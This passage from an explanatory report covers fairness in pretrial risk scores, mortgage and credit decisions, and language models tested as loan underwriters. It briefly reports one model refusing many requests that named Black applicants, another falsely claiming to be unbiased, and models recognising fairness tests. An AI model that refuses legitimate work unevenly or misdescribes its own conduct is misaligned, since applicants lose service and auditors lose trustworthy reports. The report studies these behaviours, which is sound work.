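For new criminal activity, cash bail rose by 0.4 percentage points. Signature bonds followed by an offence fell by 1.07 points, from 22.4% of all cases to 21.3%. The change in mistakes is 0.4 − 2 × 1.07, or about −1.7 points, with a margin of error of roughly 7 points. The same calculation gives increases of 0.8 points for missed court dates and 2.0 points for violence, both also well within what chance could produce. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions, though a trial of this size could miss a modest one.

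They also estimated what would have happened if the county had followed every recommendation. For missed court dates and violence, this would have produced significantly more mistakes than the judge made, and most of them would have been unnecessary cash bail. A large language model also performed worse than the judge.

This result seems to contradict the New York study because the two studies made different comparisons. Kleinberg and colleagues compared the algorithm with judges at the same detention rate. In Dane County, the decision table recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%. A harsher rule will usually require bail unnecessarily in more cases, even if it ranks defendants well. The result is therefore evidence against the table, which the county could change without changing the scores. Imai and colleagues likewise concluded that the recommendations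 may be too severe unless a county gives great weight to preventing new crimes and missed hearings.

This calculation also gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight. Someone who thinks a violent crime is much worse than unnecessary cash bail would weight them differently, and might rank the judge and the recommendations in another order.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that the 2020 analysis covers only one judge. Another judge might follow the scores more closely, or make worse decisions without them. Ben-Michael and colleagues published their study in the journal PNAS in 2025, but it has not settled what counties should do. Dane County had already announced that it would print scores for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, while researchers were still following up the cases in the trial (Clark-Bernhardt,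 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*).

Other places are still testing the tool's predictions. JSP's *Evidence to Move Forward* (2026) is a validation study of the Public Safety Assessment for Multnomah County, Oregon, meant to inform the county's next steps. Such a study can show whether people with higher scores offend more often. A county would need to compare judges who have the scores with judges who don't to learn whether the scores improve decisions.

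### Racial gaps in decisions

Flores and colleagues argued that objective risk tools could reduce racial bias even if the justice system itself is biased. The New York simulation supports this possibility, since its algorithm could reduce racial disparities along with crime. But removing either human experts or computers from the process would not automatically remove the disparities. Dressel and Farid found large racial disparities in the predictions of both COMPAS and lay people, even though the basic descriptions of defendants that the lay people read did not mention race.

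In Kentucky, Stevenson found that the 2011 law had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for different trends across regions. The economist Alex Albright found that the state's judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores. An early version of Stevenson and Doleac's Virginia study found that racial disparities grew in the courts that seemed to use the scores most.

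In Dane County, 27.3% of non-white defendants and 23.4% of white defendants received cash bail when the judge saw no score, a gap of 3.9 percentage points. When the judge saw the score, 26.3% and 25.0% did, a gap of 1.3 points. This 2.6-point change could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is about 4 points. Imai and colleagues found no substantial effect on racial differences.

The gap between men and women, by contrast, widened. Without the score, 26.4% of men and 20.9% of women received cash bail. With it, 28.2% of men and 16.2% of women did. Imai and colleagues call this suggestive evidence that the score widened the gender gap, though this change, too, could be due to chance.

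Detecting a change of 2 percentage points in the racial gap would require a standard error of about 1 point. That would take roughly 16 times as many cases, or about 30,000.

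## Racial gaps in automated mortgage and credit decisions

American mortgage lending provides the large samples that the Dane County trial lacked. Lenders report millions of applications a year to the federal government, along with most applicants' race, and they consult conventional scoring models on the great majority of applications.

### What the federal data record

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA) requires most mortgage lenders to report the applications they receive. The records include the applicant's race, ethnicity, sex and income, the loan amount, the property's location and the lender's decision. Since 2018, most lenders have also had to report the applicant's credit score, the ratio of monthly debt payments to income, the loan amount relative to the property's value, and the recommendation of any automated underwriting program, such as Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter.

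To protect applicants' privacy, the public version omits credit scores and the programs' recommendations. Federal Reserve researchers can use a confidential version that includes both, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Mortgage Fairness Explorer*. Neither version shows an applicant's savings or full credit history, or whether an approved borrower repaid.

These omissions matter because a difference in denial rates alone is not evidence of discrimination. In the earlier example of two groups averaging 560 and 550 points, a lender that used one cutoff for everyone refused 16% of the first group and 31% of the second. To determine whether a lender treats people differently because of race, an analyst has to compare applicants who are alike in everything else the lender considered.

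### The Markup's analysis

In August 2021 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, published a comparison of mortgage decisions by race, using public federal data. Lenders had dismissed earlier findings by its reporter Emmanuel Martinez because the data then lacked debt ratios, loan-to-value ratios and credit scores. Once the first two were available, Martinez ran a logistic regression with 17 variables on 2.4 million applications from 2019 for conventional home-purchase loans, which have no government guarantee (*How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data*, 2021).

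Martinez reported that lenders were 1.8 times as likely to deny Black applicants as white applicants with similar finances. The ratio was 1.7 for Native American applicants, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 1.4 for Latino applicants. In Chicago, the ratio for Black applicants was 2.5.

These multiples are odds ratios, which overstate the difference in likelihood when denials are fairly common. If a white applicant has a 10% chance of denial, the odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 1.8 gives a similar Black applicant odds of 1.8 to 9, or a chance of about 17%, which is still a large gap at 1.7 times the white applicant's chance.

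The Mortgage Bankers Association's *MBA Statement on The Markup's 'Flawed Analysis' of Mortgage Lending* objected that the analysis left out credit scores, credit histories and government-backed loans, which are designed for people with lower scores and small down payments. The objection about government-backed loans is weaker, because there was a racial gap in those loans too. By Martinez's count, Black applicants obtained almost 65% of the loans they sought under the main government programme and 61% of conventional loans, while white applicants obtained about 75% of each.

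The missing credit scores are a serious problem. Among applicants for the standard conventional loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy, the median score was about 35 points higher for white applicants than for Black applicants. Lenders also cited credit history in 33% of denials of Black applicants and 21% of denials of white applicants. Martinez replied that the CFPB, which has the scores, still found higher denial rates for people of color after holding scores constant. But that finding does not show how much of The Markup's gap would have remained if its analysis had accounted for scores.

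The Markup titled its main article "The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms", but the public data contain lenders' final decisions, not the algorithms' recommendations. Julia Angwin, who was first author on *Machine Bias* and by then The Markup's editor-in-chief, acknowledged this limitation in the publication's *Investigating Racial Bias in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021) and called for the release of both the recommendations and the scores.

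### Lenders and algorithms in the confidential data

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2025), by the Federal Reserve economists Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, concluded that different treatment by race plays a smaller role in denials than earlier research suggested. Their 2024 working paper of the same title covers nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019, including government-backed loans, that lenders ran through one of three automated underwriting programs. These programs are not allowed to use race or proxies for it, such as neighbourhood.

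| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender denied the application | 8% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Program did not recommend approval | 5% | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| Average credit score | 726 | 685 | 703 | 738 |
| Average debt payments as a share of income | 38% | 43% | 42% | 40% |
| Average loan as a share of property value | 83% | 91% | 88% | 80% |

If lenders had followed the race-blind programs exactly, the gap between Black and white applicants would have been about the same. Bhutta and colleagues then used regressions to see how much of each gap the recorded facts could explain. The next table gives the unexplained difference from white applicants in percentage points.

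| | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender denials, no adjustment | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Lender denials, adjusted for the program's recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Lender denials, also adjusted for credit score, debt, income and other facts | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Program denials, no adjustment | 8.5 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Program denials, adjusted for the same facts | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

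The recorded facts explain more than three-quarters of the gap between lenders' denial rates for Black and white applicants, leaving about 2 percentage points unexplained. A well-known study of Boston in the early 1990s, which also had detailed financial records, left about 8 points unexplained for Black and Hispanic applicants. The 2-point gap is much smaller, but across the 676,000 applications from Black applicants in the data, it amounts to about 13,500 additional denials.

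Some of those denials may have legitimate causes that HMDA data don't include. The programs are not given applicants' race, yet they turned down Black applicants 1.5 percentage points more often than white applicants with the same recorded facts. Other factors, such as smaller savings, presumably led to that gap and may have influenced lenders too.

Bhutta and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing lenders. If Black applicants tend to have smaller savings, a lender with strict savings rules will refuse more of them even if it applies the rules evenly. The unexplained gap should therefore be wider at lenders that are also strict with white applicants. It was 3.8 points at the strictest third of large lenders and 0.7 points at the least strict third. Borrowers at stricter lenders also fell behind on payments less often, which suggests that the extra requirements did measure risk. But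 the comparison cannot rule out that strict lenders also leave more to underwriters' judgement, which would give prejudice more influence over decisions.

The explanation is less convincing for Hispanic and Asian applicants. Once the researchers adjusted for the recorded facts, the programs treated these applicants almost exactly like white applicants, but lenders still denied Hispanic applicants 0.9 percentage points more often and Asian applicants 1.4 points more often. Lenders often attributed these extra denials to incomplete applications or unverifiable information. These applicants may have received worse help with paperwork. In a survey of mortgage borrowers, Black borrowers were far more likely than similar white borrowers to report delays that forced them to redo documents.

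Automation did not remove the unexplained gap either. At online lenders that automate more of the process, the gap was about 3.9 points for Black applicants, nearly twice the figure at other lenders. Bhutta and colleagues take this as evidence that biased human judgement is not the cause. Borrowers also cannot assume that a more automated lender will have a smaller gap.

All these comparisons assume that applicants with the same credit score have equally risky credit records. Bhutta and colleagues set aside whether scores are equally informative for everyone and whether earlier discrimination in jobs or lending helped lower some applicants' scores.

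### Noisy scores and thin credit files

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked the credit reports of 50 million anonymised consumers to property records and demographic data. They then tested how well mortgage applicants' VantageScore credit scores at the time they applied predicted later default. To include rejected applicants, they checked whether those people kept up payments on other debts, such as car loans.

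Blattner and Nelson found that credit scores predicted default less well for minority and low-income applicants, with an area under the ROC curve 7% to 9% lower than for others. In a separate model of lenders' decisions, they estimated that the random error in minority applicants' scores was typically 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores.

Random error can harm a group even when its scores are right on average. Suppose two groups of 100 applicants each contain 75 safe people with a 4% risk of default and 25 risky people with a 60% risk, so the average risk in both groups is 18%. The lender from the opening section refuses anyone with a risk above about 14%. The first group has long credit histories, so the score separates safe applicants from risky ones, and the lender approves the 75 safe ones. The second group has thin files, with too few loans or years of history to tell people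 apart, so everyone in it scores 18% and the lender refuses all 100.

The lender also misses out on profit. With the earlier profit of $1,000 on each repaid loan and loss of $6,000 on each default, lending to the 75 safe people in the second group would have earned it $54,000. Relaxing the cutoff would not recover that profit, because lending to all 100 people would lose $26,000. Thin files can also help applicants. If the group's average risk had been 10%, the lender would have approved everybody, including the risky people.

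In the earlier example of a score based on district alone, the lender could have fixed the problem by asking for applicants' incomes. Here the credit file doesn't contain the missing information. Blattner and Nelson tried training a separate model for each group and giving minority borrowers more weight in a shared model. Neither method narrowed the accuracy gap much, even with machine-learning models that used hundreds of facts from credit reports. Differences in the files, such as fewer loans, shorter histories and past defaults, explained about half of the gap.

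Making credit scores equally precise across racial groups would cut the gaps in approval rates by up to half, according to one estimate from a simulated mortgage market. The simulation holds each group's underlying default risk constant, so it isolates the effect of imprecise scores but does not predict what a real reform would achieve. Imprecision can also perpetuate itself, since someone who cannot get a loan has no chance to build a record of repaying one.

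These results change what "explained" means in the HMDA studies. A regression that adjusts for credit scores will count a denial as explained by risk even if the score was low only because the applicant's credit file was thin. Bhutta and colleagues mention better credit-history data as one way to reduce the remaining disparities. Researchers at the Philadelphia Fed have suggested lowering the score needed for approval in low- and moderate-income areas, Technical.ly reported. Whether that would pay for itself depends on how many safe borrowers score just below the old cutoff.

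### More flexible models

Replacing a simple model with a more flexible one can improve predictions overall without helping every group equally. *Predictably Unequal?*, a 2022 Journal of Finance paper by the economist Andreas Fuster and colleagues, compared traditional and machine-learning models of mortgage default and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the newer technology.

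A more accurate model can create a racial gap in loan approvals even if it never uses race. Suppose a simple model gives all 200 applicants from two racial groups of 100 a 10% risk of default. A better model finds a pattern that divides them into 100 people with a 5% risk and 100 with a 15% risk. If the lower-risk half includes 65 members of one group and 35 of the other, a lender that rejects anyone with a risk above 14% would approve everyone under the simple model, but only those 65 and 35 applicants under the better one.

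Combinations of permitted facts may also serve as a proxy for race in a flexible model. But flexibility doesn't always widen approval gaps. Blattner and Nelson cited a 2020 version of Fuster's study as a warning that machine learning could reduce approval rates for disadvantaged groups. Bhutta and colleagues cite the published version for the finding that more sophisticated models could slightly reduce gaps in denials.

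In *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025) matched HMDA records to the repayment histories of 39.3 million loans made between 2004 and 2021. Within two years, 8.3% of Black borrowers and 2.3% of white borrowers had fallen at least 90 days behind. A machine-learning model that excluded race underestimated Black applicants' risk, an error that would favour them on average.

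Some people in the study had sent nearly identical applications to more than one lender. Among those whom one lender refused and another approved, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, which suggests that lenders' standards for Black applicants were, if anything, slightly lower. Yet among people with several applications who did not default, Black applicants were 6 percentage points less likely to have had them all approved.

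Both findings can be true, and noisy scores are one possible reason. A score can overestimate a group's creditworthiness on average and still fail to identify many of the group's most reliable members. Elzayn and colleagues applied six fairness measures and got conflicting results, much as ProPublica and Northpointe did with COMPAS. Their estimates of how much more often lenders deny similar Black applicants also varied more than sixfold, depending on which facts they held constant and how they modelled them.

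### Models trained on past mortgage decisions

The underwriting programs and credit scores discussed so far predict default. Other models copy loan officers' decisions, including any prejudice in them. Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, tested how much of that prejudice would remain if the model never saw applicants' ethnicity.

Tenev, an economist at a federal bank regulator, took 2,067,993 real applications from 2018 and added artificial bias. He switched randomly chosen approvals of Hispanic applicants to denials until their denial rate roughly doubled, from 9.5% to 19.3%. He then trained a gradient-boosted tree model on the altered decisions, using data such as credit score, debt, income, property type and county, but not ethnicity.

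The model denied 17.3% of Hispanic applicants and 6.4% of others. Because Tenev had chosen the switched applications at random, nothing in an individual file could explain why one person was refused and another approved. Instead, the model marked down people whose files resembled those of Hispanic applicants. This result reproduces, with real files, the pattern in the earlier example of loan officers and districts.

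Tenev compared three ways of correcting the model, and also tested leaving ethnicity out. He set every cutoff to roughly match the biased data's overall denial rate of 7.2%, so even a perfect correction would have denied somewhat more people than lenders actually did.

| | Hispanic applicants denied | Others denied |
|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| Decisions with added bias | 19.3% | 6.2% |
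| Leave ethnicity out | 17.3% | 6.4% |
| Average the predictions for both ethnicities | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| Use the more favourable of the two predictions | 13.6% | 6.7% |
| Penalise association with ethnicity during training | 10.9% | 6.9% |

The two methods in the middle of the table include ethnicity during training, so that the model's estimate for ethnicity captures the bias and less of it ends up in the estimates for county or property type. To judge an applicant, the program makes one prediction as if the person were Hispanic and another as if they were not, then combines them, so two people whose files differ only in ethnicity always get the same answer.

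The penalty method produced the smallest gap but was the worst at reproducing the lenders' original decisions. It ranked a random denied applicant below a random approved one 70% of the time, compared with about 78% for the other methods. It also missed more of the applicants lenders had denied, some of whom might have struggled to repay.

The best correction depends on how the bias arose. In a second experiment, Tenev switched approvals to denials in the neighbourhoods with the highest proportions of Hispanic residents. Using the more favourable prediction then left about two-thirds of the false denials of Hispanic applicants, because the switch had harmed applicants of every ethnicity in those areas. Averaging over both ethnicity and county worked much better, but a developer would have to suspect that location was a source of bias to try it.

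Tenev's results show that American mortgage files contain enough information about ethnicity for a model to copy ethnic prejudice in lending decisions without being given ethnicity as an input. Because Tenev invented the bias, the results do not show that lenders' actual decisions in 2018 were prejudiced.

### The Apple Card

In November 2019 the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that his new Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times his wife's. Cult of Mac's *Investigation into 'sexist' Apple Card concludes no discrimination* names him as the source of the complaint. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally share ownership of what they acquire while married. According to PaymentsJournal, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his limit was ten times his wife's, although they had no separate accounts or assets.

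Many people took the limits as proof that the algorithm was sexist. Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the card's credit decisions, raised both women's limits within days. The New York State Department of Financial Services opened an investigation and published its findings 16 months later in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

Investigators examined the bank's policies and ran a regression on the applications of nearly 400,000 New Yorkers. They found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. They found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, either deliberate or resulting from a neutral rule. The bank could also explain its decision on every person who had complained to the department.

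Spouses who share their money can have different credit histories. In some couples, only one person's name was on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. Couples like Heinemeier Hansson and his wife typically had different credit files, so his comparison, though it resembled a paired test, probably did not involve two applicants who differed only in sex.

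The two credit limits, then, appear to have been a false alarm about unlawful discrimination. They resemble the case of Borden and Prater, where two striking scores also persuaded readers that an algorithm was biased. In Broward County the wider data showed a large gap in false positive rates, whereas the regulator ran a regression on Apple Card applications and found no violation. Nobody could have distinguished the two cases by the anecdotes alone. The Apple Card complaints did expose poor service. The bank's agents could not explain its decisions, and customers had to wait six months to appeal, a rule the bank then dropped.

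The inquiry compared men and women with equivalent credit records, so it could not show whether those records measured both sexes equally well. If wives are less often named on mortgages, their credit files will contain less, and the resulting lower limits will not appear as a sex disparity in a regression that adjusts for credit history. The published report gives no figures from the regression, and it describes an analysis of applications, not of whether people with low limits would have repaid larger debts.

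The department warned that lawful credit scoring can carry past inequality forward. For example, payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans, typically do not report repayments to credit bureaus, but unpaid payday loans often appear on credit reports and count against the borrower.

Goldman Sachs briefly let some applicants with little or no credit history share their record of buying Apple devices, and offered those it approved a credit limit of up to $2,500. The bank ended the programme after concluding that the purchase data did not make its credit decisions more accurate.

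## Language models asked to approve loans

When a lender uses a language model to recommend whether to approve loans, researchers can test that model directly by sending it loan applications and counting its answers. They don't have to infer its behaviour from another system's mistakes.

Researchers usually run paired tests, in which two applications differ only in one trait, such as race. A loan officer might become suspicious on seeing the same file twice, but a language model has no record of the first application if each request starts a new session. A single pair proves little because a model's answers can vary by chance, so researchers turn down the model's randomness and repeat the test on many applications.

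### A mortgage application in a prompt

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) asked language models to act as mortgage underwriters. Their prompts list the facts below, shown here with invented values.

| Line in the prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Loan | 30-year fixed-rate mortgage on an owner-occupied single-family home |
| Credit score | 640 |
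| Loan amount | $270,000 |
| Loan-to-value ratio | 90% |
| Property value | $300,000 |
| Income | $80,000 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 43% |
| State | Georgia |
| Race | Black in one version, white in the other |

The model must then output 1 to approve the loan or 0 to refuse it, along with one of 15 interest rates between 3% and 10%. The prompt allows no other text, so the model gives no reasons.

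The researchers took 1,000 real applications from the 2022 HMDA records. Because the public records omit credit scores, they assigned each application three scores (640, 715 and 790). They paired each score with each of two races, which made six versions of each application and 6,000 requests to their main model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

GPT-4 Turbo recommended approving 96% of the white versions of the loan applications and 87% of the Black versions. The gap was 8.5 percentage points before rounding, or about 255 extra refusals among 3,000 Black versions. The model also recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants.

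Both gaps were wider for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, Black applicants were 13.3 percentage points less likely to be approved, and their interest rates were 0.47 percentage points higher. On an average loan of $334,000, paying 5.88% instead of 5.41% costs about $99 more a month, or $35,700 over 30 years.

Asking the model whether it was fair would not have revealed any of this. When Bowen and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate in evaluating loan applications, it replied that it relied on objective criteria and ignored personal characteristics.

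### Eight models and the 52-point figure

The same test on seven other models from 2023 and 2024 gave very uneven results.

| Model | White versions approved | Black versions approved | Extra interest for Black applicants, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | 96% | 0.19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 74% | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | 0.24 |
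| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90% | 82% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | 87% | 87% | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96% | 87% | 0.35 |

All eight models recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, and five had a statistically significant gap in approvals. Claude 3 Opus also refused about a quarter of the requests that described the applicant as Black, often citing the mention of race in the prompt, but it answered nearly every request about a white applicant. In a real lending system, those refusals could delay Black applicants more often than white applicants.

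Bowen and colleagues convert the gaps into credit-score points. On average across the models, a Black applicant would need a score about 52 points higher than a white applicant's for the same chance of approval, and about 22 points higher for the same interest rate. An early National Mortgage News article, *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works*, reported that Black applicants needed about 120 extra points for equal approval, but that figure is for GPT-4 Turbo alone. Slides from January by Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) still gave the same figure for that model.

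The conversion divides the racial gap in approval rates by the effect of one credit-score point. For GPT-4 Turbo, 61 extra points raised approvals by only 4.3 percentage points, so a gap of 8.5 percentage points equals about 120 points of credit score. A model whose approvals depend little on credit scores can therefore look very biased on this measure. Claude 3 Sonnet's approval gap of about 1 percentage point converts to roughly 75 credit-score points. The 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had a gap of 32 percentage points, but its approvals depended strongly on credit scores, so the equivalent is only about 67 points. The approval rates themselves better indicate how many applicants each model would harm.

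Further tests on GPT-4 Turbo covered other traits. Compared with applications that mentioned no race, the approval rate was 7.7 percentage points lower for Black applicants, 1.2 points lower for Hispanic applicants and 0.8 points higher for white applicants. It did not change significantly for Asian applicants. The model approved 70-year-olds 1.6 points less often than 30-year-olds and charged them 0.17 points more. It showed no significant difference between men and women.

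### Names and cities instead of race

Lenders cannot legally use race in underwriting, so a sensible lender would not put it in a prompt. Bowen and colleagues repeated the test with names that more than 80% of people in an earlier survey had perceived as Black or as white. The approval gap fell to 1.3 percentage points, equivalent to about 15 points of credit score, and the interest gap fell to 0.10 percentage points, equivalent to about 8 points.

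They also used cities to signal race. Among cities with more than 50,000 people, they compared the ones with the highest and lowest shares of Black residents in each state. In Georgia, for example, these were Stonecrest, which is 92% Black, and Alpharetta, which is 10% Black. Applicants from the city with more Black residents received interest rates 0.06 points higher, but approvals did not differ significantly. City is a weak signal of race in many states, including 12 where the two cities' shares of Black residents differed by less than 5 percentage points.

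A name or city can also suggest wealth and class, so these results isolate race less cleanly than the first experiment. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) checked what race and social class the names in their own paired tests suggested, and found that perceived class closely followed perceived race.

### Telling the model to use no bias

Bowen and colleagues sent all 6,000 requests to GPT-4 Turbo again, adding the words "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. The approval gap disappeared at every credit score, and the interest gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. Telling the model instead to comply with fair-lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest gap.

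The instruction takes almost no effort to add, and a lender could check its effect with another paired test. But the researchers tried it only on GPT-4 Turbo and only with race stated openly. They did not test whether it also removes the smaller gaps that names and cities produce, where the model would first have to detect that a name might be influencing its answer.

### Race-blind recommendations and real lenders

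Bowen and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo with real lenders using 1,000 approved loans from 2022, which they matched to Freddie Mac records of the borrowers' actual credit scores and later payments. They gave the model each application without mentioning race. The interest rates it suggested tended to be higher for loans on which lenders had charged more relative to the market at the time.

The model's suggested rates also predicted which borrowers would fall at least 30 days behind. An increase of one standard deviation in the model's rate was associated with a 5.9-percentage-point increase in the share of borrowers who fell behind, compared with 2.7 points for lenders' rates. But the model's rates added no significant information once credit scores were taken into account, so a lender could have gotten most of the benefit from the credit score alone.

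The next table shows how much more Black borrowers paid than other borrowers, in percentage points.

| | No adjustment | Adjusted for credit score, debt and loan-to-value ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Real lenders | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, race not given | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, race given | 0.68 | 0.43 |

Without race in the prompt, the model behaved much like the lenders, and differences in the borrowers' finances explained most of the gap. When the prompt included race, a large gap remained between borrowers with similar finances.

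Bowen and colleagues argue that this penalty would not maximise a lender's profits, because Black and white borrowers fell behind at similar rates. Their sample is too small to establish that. The estimated difference was 1.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points, so the 6-point difference in serious delinquency that Elzayn and colleagues found among 39.3 million loans would fit within it. The sample also includes only loans that lenders approved, so it cannot show whether the applicants the model would refuse would have repaid.

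### Intervening inside the model

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, warn lenders against relying on instructions such as "use no bias". They tested five models from 2024 that anyone can download and inspect, using 197 simulated mortgage applicants based on real lending data. When given each applicant's race and full financial profile, all five models set higher interest rates for Black applicants on average, by 0.05 to 0.32 percentage points. Four of the five gaps were larger than the 0.065 points that Popick (2022) found in real lending after adjusting for similar factors.

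The results depended heavily on what else the prompt contained. When it gave only a credit score and race, the model Command R charged Black applicants 0.97 points less than white applicants. With the full profile, it charged them 0.23 points more. Another model, Mistral, changed its answers depending on the race of the loan officer it was told to play. Given only the applicant's credit score and race, it charged Black applicants 0.31 points more in the role of a white loan officer and 0.37 points less in the role of a Black one.

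Another version of the prompt replaced race with the applicant's university, either Howard, a historically Black institution, or Brigham Young, where almost all students belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. With the full profile, Howard graduates paid between 0.01 and 0.16 points more than Brigham Young graduates. The two student bodies differ in religion as well as race, so race may not explain the whole gap.

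Cook and Kazinnik then tried to reduce the gaps by changing the models' internal calculations. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. The method has four steps:

1. Give the model pairs of sentences that differ only in the word "Black" or "white", such as two descriptions of a man with good credit applying for a loan.
2. Record the numbers at each layer and subtract one sentence's numbers from the other's.
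3. Find the main pattern in those differences across many pairs. This pattern, called a control vector, approximates how the model represents race.
4. Add or subtract a small multiple of the pattern while the model processes an application, and choose the multiple that makes the two races' results most similar.

This reduced the gaps by about a third on average and by about 70% in the best cases. With the full profile, Mistral's average gap fell from 0.14 points to 0.04, and the number of applicants whose rate depended on their race fell from 52 to 19 out of 197. The smaller Llama model barely improved. In every model, race still made a difference for at least one applicant.

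The method also has practical drawbacks. The researchers chose the best multiple using the same simulated applicants on whom they measured the improvement, so it may work less well on new ones. They also applied the change to only one race at a time. In one example, they closed the gap by moving white applicants' interest rates to match those of Black applicants. A lender doing this would need to know each applicant's race and process applications differently by race.

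### Why the two studies disagree about instructions

Bowen and colleagues judge an instruction by its effect on the model's recommendations. Cook and Kazinnik look at how the model represents race internally, and fear that an instruction hides the bias without removing it. They base that fear on their models' internal workings and sensitivity to small changes in the prompt, not on a test of the "use no bias" instruction. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) also examines whether instructions hide bias in this way, using 1,500 pairs of mortgage prompts.

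The two sets of results are compatible, because an instruction could equalise GPT-4 Turbo's approvals in one test while the model still represents race internally. Even in that test, the instruction did not work completely, since an interest gap of 0.14 points remained. Morla and colleagues describe a hiring study by Karvonen and Marks in which anti-bias instructions worked in simple prompts but stopped working when the prompts included realistic detail.

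An equal recommendation is an improvement for the applicant, whatever happens inside the model. But if the model is still biased internally, a different prompt or an update could bring back unequal recommendations, so the lender would have to repeat the paired test after every change.

### Tests that found the opposite bias, or none

Paired tests have not always found bias against Black applicants. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They used a language model to help write 70 hypothetical yes-or-no decisions, including ones about mortgages, small-business loans and credit cards. They then varied the age, race and gender of the person in each decision to produce 9,450 questions.

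When the prompt stated those traits, Claude 2.0 tended to favour women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and to disfavour people over 60. It preferred Black people to otherwise identical white people in almost all the decisions. When the prompt implied race and gender through names instead, the effects were much smaller, and the advantage for Black people was no longer statistically significant.

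Tamkin and colleagues suggest that training against racism and sexism may have made the model favour those groups in general, which would resemble Gemini's over-correction. Or the people who rated the model's answers during training may have had different preferences from the typical American voter. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal, or telling it to ignore the person's demographics, removed most of the differences, and its decisions remained highly correlated with the original ones (about 92%).

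A few months later, Claude 3 Opus approved Black mortgage applicants less often than white ones in the experiment by Bowen and colleagues. The two studies used different models and prompts, so they cannot show which difference reversed the result.

A more recent test found little evidence of bias in either direction. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Their main tests covered hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only in the person's name. About two of their 36 planned comparisons between groups would look significant by chance even if the models treated everyone alike. None was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

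This is good evidence that at least some newer models do not show large gaps based on names. It does not show what would happen if a prompt stated the applicant's race, which produced much larger gaps than names did in GPT-4 Turbo. The lending test also used only 12 credit files, and its side-by-side rankings of loan applicants were too imprecise to rule out small penalties.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that appearing first in a list improved a candidate's position by at least as much as any racial difference they measured. When they asked models to rank four copies of one application under names of different races, the models always declared a tie. When later asked the purpose of such a request, the models identified it as a test of fairness 89% of the time. But they also declared a tie when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not prove that the models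 were hiding a racial preference.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues that used 14.8 million prompts. Different signals for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on models' answers, and the choice of signal could even reverse the direction of the measured bias.

Random variation can also look like discrimination. If a researcher submits an application under names from six groups, there will be some gap between the highest and lowest scores even if the names have no effect. Morla and colleagues show that the expected gap among six random scores is about 2.25 times the expected difference between two. In an early draft of their study, they compared a six-group gap with the difference between two repeated runs and wrongly interpreted the ratio of roughly 2.4 as substantial bias.

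### What lenders use language models for

Bowen and colleagues do not expect lenders to underwrite mortgages with off-the-shelf language models, and Cook and Kazinnik acknowledge that this is not standard practice. None of the 13 banks in the European Central Bank's 2025 workshops reported using generative AI for credit scoring. In the United States, Inman's *Mortgage lenders are turning to AI to play in the big leagues* (2025) quotes executives at mortgage lenders. One wanted AI for scripts, communication and self-service. Another wanted borrowers to complete an application themselves and get a response through Desktop Underwriter, a conventional program that would still assess the risk.

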